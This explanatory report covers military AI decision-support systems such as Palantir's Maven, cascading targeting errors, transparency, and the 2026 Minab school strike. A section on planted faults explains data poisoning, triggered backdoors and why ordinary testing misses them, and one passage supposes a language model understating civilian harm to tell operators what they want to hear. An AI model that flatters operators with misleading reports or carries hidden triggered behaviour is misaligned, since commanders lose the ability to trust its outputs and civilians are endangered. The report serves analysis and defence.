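# AI decision support in military command: transparency failures, hidden errors and data poisoning

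## What a military decision-support system does and where errors enter

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, target nominations or options to a human who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees. A navigation app that proposes a route to a driver is also decision-support software. Armed forces use such tools to move supplies, run air defence and estimate the effects of a weapon. More recently, systems based on machine learning have taken on much of the work of finding targets and proposing how to strike them. US forces used these systems on a very large scale in the 2026 war with Iran.

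Decision-support tools differ in how much of the analysis they do. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort them into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive tools. A descriptive tool might label a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A prescriptive tool might also recommend long-range artillery as the best way to destroy it. Large platforms do both and also forecast the enemy's next move.

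Traditional tools and those built with machine learning also differ in how they arrive at an output. A traditional tool follows a rule that somebody wrote, such as the formula for an aircraft's range given its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone can check the formula. In machine learning, developers instead give a program a large set of examples with the right answers attached (the training data), and the program adjusts its own settings until its answers fit. The result is called a model. In an example from *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a model identifies missiles by how closely an object resembles the things that people labelled "missile" in the training data. Nobody wrote that rule down, and it is often unclear why the model gave a particular answer. This leaves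 room for hidden errors, which are accidental or planted faults that people relying on the output cannot see from it.

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and applies force without further human intervention, whereas a decision-support system gives its output to a person, who decides whether to act. Policy relies heavily on this difference. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. But the difference is easy to overstate, because it concerns only who acts last. Both can use the same target-recognition software. Holland Michel warns in the ICRC study that when one tool merges many analytical steps into a single output, the person at the end may have nothing left to do except approve or refuse. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word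 "support" because it implies that the tool strengthens human judgement, which is disputed.

### The Maven Smart System

US forces use the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the American data-analysis company Palantir, to fuse intelligence and build target lists. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East exceeded four million hours. Maven's first product was a set of detections, which were objects that an algorithm had marked in drone video. Units displayed them in whatever viewing software they already had. In 2018 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, began working with Palantir and others on a dedicated display. Palantir's prototype gradually prevailed, according to Lawfare.

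The platform has since replaced "six, eight, ten" separate analysis systems, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people used it by September 2026, twice as many as in January, and that officials credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

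Much of what the public knows about how Maven works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished Palantir documents that outsiders cannot check. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources. The explainer reports that in a 2023–2024 exercise series, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell of more than two thousand. This comparison measures productivity and does not show how often either cell was wrong.

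Maven uses two different kinds of AI. One is computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images and video. On a Maven screen, a yellow box marks a possible target in a live drone feed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over this part of the work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* reports that the models detect, identify and characterise objects with high accuracy, but the agency is describing models it runs itself.

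A large language model, by contrast, learns from enormous amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. It comes in later in Maven, where users can question it in plain English, have it work through documents they upload, or ask it for possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. A vision model may mistake a farm trailer for a rocket launcher, while a language model may write a fluent but false sentence about a trailer that the vision model identified correctly.

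Until 2026 Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven had left Claude "months ago" and that its users were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The following month the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

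### One target through the chain

The steps below follow an invented target, a long shed at the edge of a military base that may hold rocket launchers. Real targeting returns to earlier steps, and a building can be in the records for years before anyone photographs it, but it has to pass all of these steps.

The first stage is collecting data. Satellites photograph the shed, a drone films the road beside it, antennas pick up radio traffic, and people nearby post about lorries moving at night. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery, so software examines most of it first. Spoofed inputs can enter at this stage. These are false or disguised data shown to a working system during operations, such as an inflatable launcher parked in the yard or a forged radio signal, and they don't change the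 system's training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists uneven sensor coverage among the things that skew a system's output. If the drone flies only by day, the night traffic is missing from every later stage.

Next, a vision model scans the frames, draws a box around a wheeled object beside the shed and labels it a launcher with, say, 90 per cent confidence. How far to trust that figure depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated model reports 90 per cent confidence, it is right nine times in ten. A badly calibrated model may be right only six times in ten while displaying the same figure.

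Even good calibration holds only under the conditions in which it was measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained and tested on and those it meets in use, such as snow where the training footage showed desert, or a make of trailer that appeared in none of it. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail when conditions shift in this way. Such shifts are usually accidental in civilian life, but in war an enemy tries to cause them, and Holland Michel expects adversaries' changes of behaviour to make training data obsolete quickly. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the head of the geospatial agency has claimed that its models match or beat humans at detection and tracking. That could be true of the test images without showing much about how well the models would identify a particular shed in particular weather.

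Errors can enter through data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data, or of the stored records it consults, so that it gives wrong outputs. Crude poisoning makes a model less accurate overall, so testers have a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor, which some sources call a "trojan", is harder to notice because the planted behaviour stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, if the trigger is a pattern painted on a roof, the model could identify launchers correctly in every ordinary test image but label those under the painted roof as civilian lorries. Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour occurs. The attacker wants this rate to be high while accuracy on all other inputs stays normal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a backdoor that makes a model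 target allied forces. Their evidence comes from experiments with commercial models, and they cite no case from a fielded military system.

In Maven, analysts are supposed to review the labels before anyone uses them. In the next step, fusion, staff and software combine the detection with other intelligence, such as an intercepted call that mentions "the long building", an old photograph or an informant's report. Cukor has said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. A language model can now write the combined account in seconds, but it can also fabricate information. CSET notes that these models present incorrect information confidently and invent justifications for it. Omissions are probably harder to catch. If the translator of the intercept added "building uncertain" and the summary drops those two words, someone who reads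 only the summary can't tell that the translator had doubts. An attacker can also exploit the stored documents, since a forged report in the files can mislead a model even if its training data was clean.

If the assessment holds up, the shed gets an entry in the target database, the official record of facilities and their military classification, which staffs use to draw up strike lists. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the American database and gives each target a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. There are two systems, the old Modernized Integrated Database and its successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which GAO's *Defense Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditors, calls MARS.

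The typical fault at this step is an outdated entry, which can occur without any AI. For example, the army moves out of a shed and a farmers' cooperative rents it, but the database still lists it as vehicle storage. A provenance record, which shows where a piece of data came from, when, and who changed it, could show that nobody had checked the shed for nine years, but only if the database keeps such a record and someone reads it.

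Nomination means proposing the shed for a strike list, and ranking sets its place there. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worked example, analysts receive a ranked list in which every entry carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. Ranking requires a criterion, and a poor one can make the list misleading even when every fact on it is correct. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that if training rewarded confirmed finds, a system might come to favour easy, low-value targets over important ones. Such a system would rank a large, stationary shed fairly high.

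Next, the user selects the shed and Maven produces strike options, comparing the aircraft and other weapons in reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions a demonstration in which a Pentagon official said that the software "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow. Much of this step is arithmetic, and it may well be the most dependable part of the chain. It is also the part least able to expose an earlier mistake, because Maven calculates a flight time just as exactly when the building is the wrong one.

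The estimate of civilian harm is less certain, because it depends on who the planners think is inside. In the same worked example, the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already on station. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast and revises its estimate of the harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that a language model might understate the harm because it has learned to tell operators what they want to hear.

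A commander gives approval, with a military lawyer available. Defense One (2026) notes that US policy still requires humans to select every target, while planners at Central Command find that AI lets them do hours or days of work in seconds. The characteristic error at this stage is automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Holland Michel expects this bias to be worse when the output fits what the user already believed.

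After the strike, staff use the same platform to assess the damage from the drone feed. The footage shows that the shed's roof has collapsed, which confirms that the weapon hit the shed but may not show what was inside. If staff log "target destroyed" and developers later retrain a model on those logs, the training data will include the original mistake labelled as a correct identification.

### How an early mistake hardens into a fact

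Each handover in this chain passes on a conclusion but tends to lose the reasons for it. For example, "Probably a launcher, partly hidden, poor light" becomes "launcher, 90 per cent", then "launchers present" in a summary, then a category in a database, and then a line on a list, without anyone having lied. In the ICRC study, Holland Michel calls the result "cascading errors", meaning that a mistake in one function carries through all the functions after it.

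A little arithmetic shows what the commander cannot see. Suppose the final screen gives 90 per cent confidence that the building in the picture is the one in the database, and that this figure is honest. Suppose also that database entries of this age are right only 80 per cent of the time. The strike is sound only if both things hold:

P(valid target) = P(record is right) × P(match is right, given the record) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

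The numbers are invented. The screen still shows 90 per cent because the last step measured only its own uncertainty and treated the record as correct.

Agreement between sources can also be misleading. If two independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred, which is why analysts value corroboration. If the second source copied the first, the risk stays at one in ten. Copying is easy to miss in a system that combines many sources. For example, an analyst classifies the shed by looking it up in the database, a language model cites both the analyst and the database, and a reader counts two sources where there is one. Repeated review may not help either. In February 2026, a US strike hit a school at Minab in Iran. According to a letter from Senator Kaine's office, an analyst had reportedly questioned the site's classification as early as 2019,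 but later reviews kept confirming it as a military target. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target entries automatically with public services such as Google Maps. This could provide an independent check, because a commercial map is unlikely to have copied its labels from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

A high volume of targets makes these problems worse. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. If one in a hundred were wrong, again a made-up figure, 130 of the 13,000 would be errors, and they would look the same on the list as the correct ones.

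### Transparency to whom

Transparency is the extent to which a user, tester or outsider can see what a system relied on, how uncertain its output is and how well it performs. It takes at least three forms, depending on who is looking, though people often argue about it as if it were one quantity.

A system can be transparent to its user. An analyst looking at a shed on the screen, for example, would have a link from its label to the original frame, the date of the database entry, a calibrated score, and the translator's words "building uncertain", left in place. The ICRC asks for roughly this when it says users should be able to understand and challenge an output and check it against another source. They also need time to do so.

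A developer can be transparent to the military buyer by disclosing what data went into a model, how it performed in tests, where it is known to fail and when it has changed. An operator cannot work these things out from a targeting screen. Disclosure is more complicated for Maven because one company's platform carries other companies' models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that the commercial models have been tested enough for security and reliability, and they want purchasing standards that require sellers to disclose how far a model's workings can be interpreted. The replacement of Claude shows why this information matters to a buyer. Michael's public case for the new models, as Vincent reported it, was that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Both are merits, but neither shows how often the models make errors, and any test results the Pentagon had for Claude were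 for a model it no longer used.

A military can also be transparent to outsiders, including legislators, allies, journalists and the public. Some limits are justified, because an enemy who knew which conditions confuse a detector would try to create them. But secrecy now extends well beyond such details. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office listed only two officials on its leadership page, and that spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. The office had just been renamed the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order on terminology. A source who asked not to be named disclosed that the director appointed in the summer had already left the post.

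## Four views of where the danger lies

People who study, build or use military decision-support systems disagree about what is most likely to go wrong with them. Some worry that the software can make mistakes that the person approving its output can't see. Others blame old records and overworked analysts, and want more software. Security specialists point to enemies who tamper with data or models. Some writers on military command think the demand for transparency distracts armed forces from training people to handle systems that nobody will ever fully understand.

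The views overlap: Rosen and Anderson-Samways, for example, give arguments for both the first and the third. But the views lead to different priorities. An army that believed the first would slow its targeting down, while one that believed the second would buy more of the tools that speed it up.

### Errors that the software conceals

The first argument is that a decision-support system merges many judgements into one output, and its recipient can't see which were weak and has too little time to redo them. The system has also already narrowed the options. If a mistake affected which options remained, even a careful commander can approve a flawed choice in good faith.

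Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander with a ranked list of ten targets can remove the fourth, but will find it much harder to object to the criterion behind the ranking or notice that the system left off an eleventh site. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore reject the presumption that a tool preserves human judgement as long as it only shapes the use of force and a person carries it out.

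They also expect the problem to grow as the systems improve. Analysts hand over more of the reasoning, lose practice at it, and become worse at spotting bad recommendations, which gives them another reason to defer. A better system would make fewer errors, but reviewers would be less likely to catch the ones that remained. One of their examples is a system whose training rewarded advice "coherent with existing doctrine". It might do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly, but its advice would probably still look sound to an officer who had learned the same doctrine.

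Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks that June, raises three concerns: testing, speed and judgement. On testing, the organisation argues that engineers can't verify AI systems with the formal methods they use for conventional ones, so they rely on simulations and trials. These give only partial evidence of how a system will behave, and armed forces are putting systems into use before completing even those tests. Data from one war may also be a poor basis for testing systems for use in another.

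The argument about speed rests on the laws of war, which oblige an attacker to take all feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, but Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chose a fast method of attack can't then plead that it had no time to check. Its examples include ASGARD, a British prototype that the army presented in 2025 as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. In Iran, according to media reports that Al-Monitor cites, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average exaggerates the haste, since staffs work in parallel and can select fixed targets long before a war. But they can't have reviewed in advance a strike on a launcher that appeared on the road that morning.

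On judgement, Human Rights Watch argues that an unreliable inference may look no different from a reliable one on the screen, or in the reports that staff write afterwards. Commanders then make their legal judgement from a picture of events whose accuracy they cannot check. The briefing gives five reasons why a user may be unable to question an output:

- The model leaves no readable evidence of its reasoning.
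- Nobody has disclosed what data went into the system.
- The result came out of an interaction between sensors, classifiers and displays.
- The details are classified or a trade secret.
- There is no documentation, training, procedure or time.

Only the first comes from how machine learning works. A military could fix most of the last with money and time, so "the AI is a black box" at best partly explains why a user cannot check it.

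The organisation's main example of degraded judgement is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly nominated tens of thousands of people as suspected members of Palestinian armed groups. *+972 Magazine* reported that intelligence officers spent around 20 seconds on each nomination. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* includes the Israeli military's statement that human analysts make the final call. Both accounts can be true, because a person can make a final call in 20 seconds.

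Part of Human Rights Watch's argument would hold even if the software were proven to make fewer mistakes than people do. The organization reads the law as forbidding attackers to use a weapon or method whose effects they cannot anticipate, whether or not a given strike kills any civilians. It wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have put safeguards in place.

The rest of the argument depends on comparing AI software with older staff methods, which its proponents mostly don't do. They describe how AI software can conceal an error, but a staff using paper files and a 1980s database can conceal one too.

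### Old records and tired analysts

The second group starts from that comparison. Its members argue that most targeting errors start with wrong or missing information, and that analysts often miss the right information because there is too much to search and it sits in separate systems. Software can search all of it and doesn't get tired. They conclude that holding the software back leaves in place the errors that already kill civilians.

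Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that soldiers used to watch drone footage for 16 hours a day and that "they get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things", according to Pirate Wires. Early versions of Maven did not solve this problem, and Stanley concluded that "the real issue is workflow". The vision models could find cars and people, but staffs still made decisions with whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper, chat and email, and had no good way to bring the detections into that process.

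The state of the records supports this diagnosis. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* finding that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. An analyst can correctly record that a building has changed, and planners can still draw up the strike list from a different system. This failure can happen without AI, and a fairly simple program could prevent it.

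The school strike at Minab became the main example. In March 2026, less than three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, most of them unnamed, blamed the people who had compiled and checked the target list. Albergotti added that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, since software could have compared old satellite images with new ones or searched the internet. According to the article, the US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site of a kind that staffs choose in advance.

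Later reporting suggests that account is incomplete. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review named over-reliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays the finding in an openly partisan newsletter, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates it.

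Palantir built its Collateral Concern Check around the second argument. The tool draws a circle around a proposed target and searches chosen data sets for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites inside it. It always searches the No Strike List, a global register of certain protected places. Air & Space Forces Magazine, describing a June 2025 demonstration, reports that the list can be out of date, so the company wants to add newer sources such as phone locations, social media posts and aid workers' reports. AI tools would scan the photographs, videos and documents that staff have no time to review, and a targeting officer would confirm or reject each finding.

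A farmers' cooperative now rents the shed from the earlier example. A search of the No Strike List would probably return nothing, because nobody registered the cooperative. A search of phone locations might show thirty phones there every weekday, which would be a real gain over a manual review. But the user sets the radius, picks the data sets and decides how many checks to run. A user who checked only the No Strike List would find nothing and could be falsely reassured.

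Advocates also point to the harm done by delay. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told the magazine that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria. He recalled that restrictive rules had once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. On this reasoning, software that assured commanders more quickly about civilians would save lives by reducing both errors and delays. Yet Deptula would not use such tools in a war with China, where there might be thousands of targets a day and the important ones would be in deep bunkers away from civilians. If other commanders agree, the best-developed example of error-catching software could go unused when strikes are most frequent.

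Palantir's position on responsibility fits this view. In its response to criticism over Gaza, the company maintains that its software leaves consequential decisions to the relevant experts. Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, told the BBC that "there's always a human in the loop" and that the military remains responsible for how it uses the output, according to MyJoyOnline. Holders of the first view would reply that they accept a human is involved, and that their complaint is about what that human can see.

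The company's claims about the Iran war are also slightly in tension. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports an interview in which Shyam Sankar, the company's technology chief, called the war the first large-scale combat operation that AI had made "substantially more productive". Defenders of the software credit it for the tempo and blame people for the errors. Both could be right if Maven sped up the strikes and left the old classifications unchanged, but a faster system would then pass on old errors sooner and in larger numbers. Albergotti, who is sympathetic to the technology, concedes that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

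Palantir also has a financial interest in this diagnosis. It filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency for refusing to consider a commercial product in place of MARS, the agency's unfinished successor to the old target database. In the filing, which Axios obtained and reported on in *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026), the company alleges waste and unreliable results. The agency answered that MARS already consists mostly of commercial software. The diagnosis may still be correct, and Congress's auditors had criticised the database system in 2020. But Palantir's financial interest makes its word weak evidence that its own product would solve the problem.

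A public error rate, with and without Maven, would help, but none exists. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the Iran war, according to Al-Monitor. By November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) presents as preparation for a divided Washington. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published the same day as the TIME article, disputed the premise and found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy.

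### Faults that an enemy plants

The third argument, unlike the first two, concerns deliberate errors. Armed forces build on data and models that they did not create, so an adversary can corrupt this material before they receive it. A competent adversary will design the fault to stay hidden during tests, so good test results are poor evidence that a model is clean. A command should therefore not presume that a model of unknown origin is clean.

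IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, took this seriously enough to fund a programme on detecting backdoors in trained models. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives the fullest recent statement of the argument. Israel's cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research arm supported the project.

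Hershkovitz notes that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune a public model, training it further on a smaller set of their own data. Whatever an attacker hid in the public model can carry over into classified work. Large language models are trained in several stages, an attacker can tamper with any of them, and the organisations that deploy the models rarely re-check the whole sequence. Leaving corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it may be enough, so an attacker may never need to break into a military network. Since many systems draw on the same few public data sets, models and software libraries, one successful attack can spread to thousands of users.

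Hershkovitz contrasts poisoning with propaganda, which works only if somebody reads and believes it. A poisoned page can influence an analyst who never sees it, through a summary from a trusted tool that drew on the page.

Why ordinary testing doesn't help can be put in terms of odds. Let "pass" mean that a model does well on a set of normal test images:

odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × P(pass | backdoor) ÷ P(pass | clean)

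If the test images never contain the trigger, a well-made backdoored model passes about as often as a clean one. The fraction is then close to 1, so the odds stay about the same. Testing a thousand more images of the same kind would not change this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that, according to some research, such behaviour can persist even through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

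The same formula gives no figure for the pre-test odds of poisoning, which depend on who trained the model, who could reach the data and how much effort an attack takes. The argument is therefore a reason not to presume that a model is clean, but it doesn't show that the model is probably poisoned.

The fault may also go unnoticed in the field. Hershkovitz says a poisoned forecasting model could misallocate supplies gradually, and staff would mistake this for the normal decline of an ageing model. Often nobody on the ground can check the labels given to satellite images, so a poisoned classifier could run undetected for months. A fault could also stay dormant until a crisis. Hershkovitz therefore tells commands to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan to work under that uncertainty. They should know where data came from, how it entered the system and how much confidence it deserves.

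The memorandum acknowledges that this advice has a drawback. Mere suspicion of poisoning can lead commanders to slow down, overrule their tools or abandon them. An enemy might therefore get some of the benefit of poisoning a model just by claiming to have done so.

The argument's logic is stronger than the public evidence for it. Hershkovitz's four main cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, manipulation of Wikipedia and a large image collection, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None involves a fielded military system. The memorandum also includes a well-known illustration in which a small sticker makes a vision model read a stop sign as a speed limit. It doesn't quite fit, because the experiment Hershkovitz cites for it spoofed the input to models that nobody had poisoned. Military cases could be missing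 from the public record because victims have good reason to keep quiet, or because attacks haven't succeeded.

### Trust through experience

The fourth view is that advanced models will remain opaque. Explanations of their behaviour can be wrong, so users have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the output. People already rely on others whose minds they can't inspect, and learn from experience when to do so. Armed forces should therefore focus on training, long familiarity with each system, and limits on when anyone may use it.

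Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares military AI to military dogs. A handler can't explain how a combat assault dog reaches its decisions, but has seen it in training and in the field and can sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants the people who operate military AI to think of themselves as handlers too. They would be present while developers train the model, learn what data it gets, watch its mistakes and try to trick it. They would stay involved in repairs after a mission. They would also be responsible for the result and have a duty to stop a strike if they judged the system unsafe in those conditions. Wood argues that an army can't buy a trained model and expect to use it well, just as it can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger.

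Part of the case rests on what trust means. Wood draws on the psychologists Malle and Ullman, who found that people use the word for four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A targeting system that found and hit enemy vehicles every time but took no account of the civilians beside them would be reliable and capable, but a commander would still be wrong to trust it with the decision to strike. Extensive testing can show that a system is reliable and capable without anyone seeing inside the model.

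In Wood's view, explanations can even do harm, because a plausible one may give handlers a false sense of security and dull their instinct that something is off. But Wood accepts that a record of how a system reached an output could help someone who already knows the system well to spot a mistake. Wood leaves it to experiments to show which effect is larger.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, distinguishes outputs that someone can in principle check, such as whether an object is an enemy vehicle, from predictions and plans. For checkable outputs, Pfaff accepts the usual grounds for trust, including provenance, validation and calibration. But nobody can check a plan, or a prediction of what the enemy will do next week, at the moment of decision. Even the outcome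 may not show whether it was sound, since a plan can fail although it was the best one available, or succeed through causes unrelated to the reasoning behind it.

For these outputs, Pfaff would judge the staff and its software together, by how well they fit the situation. In every planning cycle, commanders would ask whether the system presents what matters in a form people can grasp, whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations of what is going on, and whether the staff revises its picture when events contradict it. They would watch for the answers getting worse. This is closer to how commanders already judge a combat unit than to how engineers test a model.

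Pfaff also borrows a paradox from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues. People pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right, so a system may be most dangerous when it is most reliable. If so, a system that tests well will make fewer errors, but people will be less likely to catch the ones it makes. The same observation could also support Rosen and Anderson-Samways's argument.

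The handler model is hard to apply to Maven. More than 100,000 people use the platform, and few of them can have been present while outside companies trained its language models. When those models changed in 2026, a user who had learned over two years where Claude tended to go wrong would have had to start again with Grok. Users also learn from experience only if they find out when the system was wrong. A dog's handler sees the dog go for the wrong person, but an analyst may never learn what was in the shed. Wood admits in a footnote that trusting a pet doesn't by itself make an owner good at predicting it, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary.

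Planted faults are even harder for this view to deal with, because a backdoor causes no odd behaviour for a handler to learn until its trigger appears. Wood lists poisoned data among the ways machines differ from dogs, along with the danger that one failure will spread across many networked platforms.

Both writers argue only that seeing more of a model's workings will not make an untrained staff competent, and that for forecasts and plans it often won't tell a commander whether to act. Neither wants opaque systems for their own sake, and Pfaff asks for designs that "make uncertainty visible", which is a form of transparency to the user.

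### Five questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about law and values, such as whether a force may use a method whose effects it can't foresee. Much of the rest depends on five questions that evidence could answer.

1. **What failed in the known cases?** Old records and missed warnings would favour the second view. The first needs something more, namely signs that people would have caught the error if the software had not hurried them or done the checking in their place. One strike could show both.

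2. **Can a command know how well a system performs in use?** The claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than analysts requires a count of mistakes. A handler's feel for a system requires regular news of when it was wrong. If neither is available in wartime, confidence in a system rests on tests that its makers or buyers ran beforehand, under other conditions.

3. **Do human reviewers catch errors that the system doesn't show?** Palantir and the Pentagon rely on a person at the end of the process. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect that person to miss a good deal under time pressure, and the paradox that Pfaff cites would make the most dependable systems the worst in this respect.

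4. **How feasible is poisoning, and can anyone find it?** This depends on how much data an attacker must corrupt, what access that takes, and whether defenders can detect the result in the data or in the finished model. If poisoning is cheap and hard to find, then neither a good test record nor years of experience with a system would rule it out.

5. **Which kinds of transparency help, and against which errors?** The date on a database entry could expose an outdated classification but would do nothing about a backdoor. A written explanation might help a practised analyst and falsely reassure a new one.

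## The school strike at Minab: what failed and who could have seen it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 120 children died. The planners apparently meant to hit a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been within the base's grounds, and US records still listed the site as military.

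The reporting on the strike rests on fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, *The New York Times* or the Associated Press, and other outlets then repeated those accounts, sometimes crediting the wrong outlet. In June, for example, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that an analyst had spotted the school years earlier. The Decoder credits what appears to be the same article to the *Los Angeles Times*, and ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of it, credits it to *The Wall Street Journal*.

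### A school in the photographs, a base in the records

The conversion of the building was visible from space. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* analysis of the satellite imagery. CNN did its own, which 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Together with Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, they give this sequence:

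| Date | What the images show | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base share one compound | 袁 |
| Mid-2015 to 2016 | Separate entrances appear, and a fence divides the school from the base | The Philadelphia Inquirer; 袁 |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch, playground markings | Erfan |
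| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| December 2025 | Many people apparently playing in the school yard | 袁 |

The school could also be found without satellite imagery. It had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times. Albergotti adds that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

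In 2019 a US intelligence analyst reviewing possible future targets noticed that the site had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. *The New York Times* had earlier reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Reviewers looked at the site several times in the following years without correcting the entry, according to Manson's sources in ИноСМИ. A US official similarly said in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that the analyst's discovery did not spread far enough between staffs and agencies, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

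Reports differ on how old the planners' information was. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources said the intelligence on the school was ten years old. A picture from 2016 would have shown a fence and a second entrance, which a busy reviewer could easily miss. A picture from 2019 should also have shown a football pitch and playground markings, if it was as sharp as the commercial images. In that case, old imagery can't fully explain the error, because someone had a picture of a school and left it labelled as a military site.

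### MIDB and MARS

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand, so when a building's use changes, the database doesn't show it until someone types it in.

Updating by hand is also slow. A former senior intelligence official told Manson that in the mid-2010s some staff worked double shifts and weekends to refresh old entries. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies took more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets there with new imagery and other intelligence. Agencies therefore choose which countries and which kinds of sites to keep current.

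Minab seems to have been a low priority in that choice. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. When President Trump made the Iranian navy a top priority of the war, planners suddenly needed records that the agency had had little reason to maintain.

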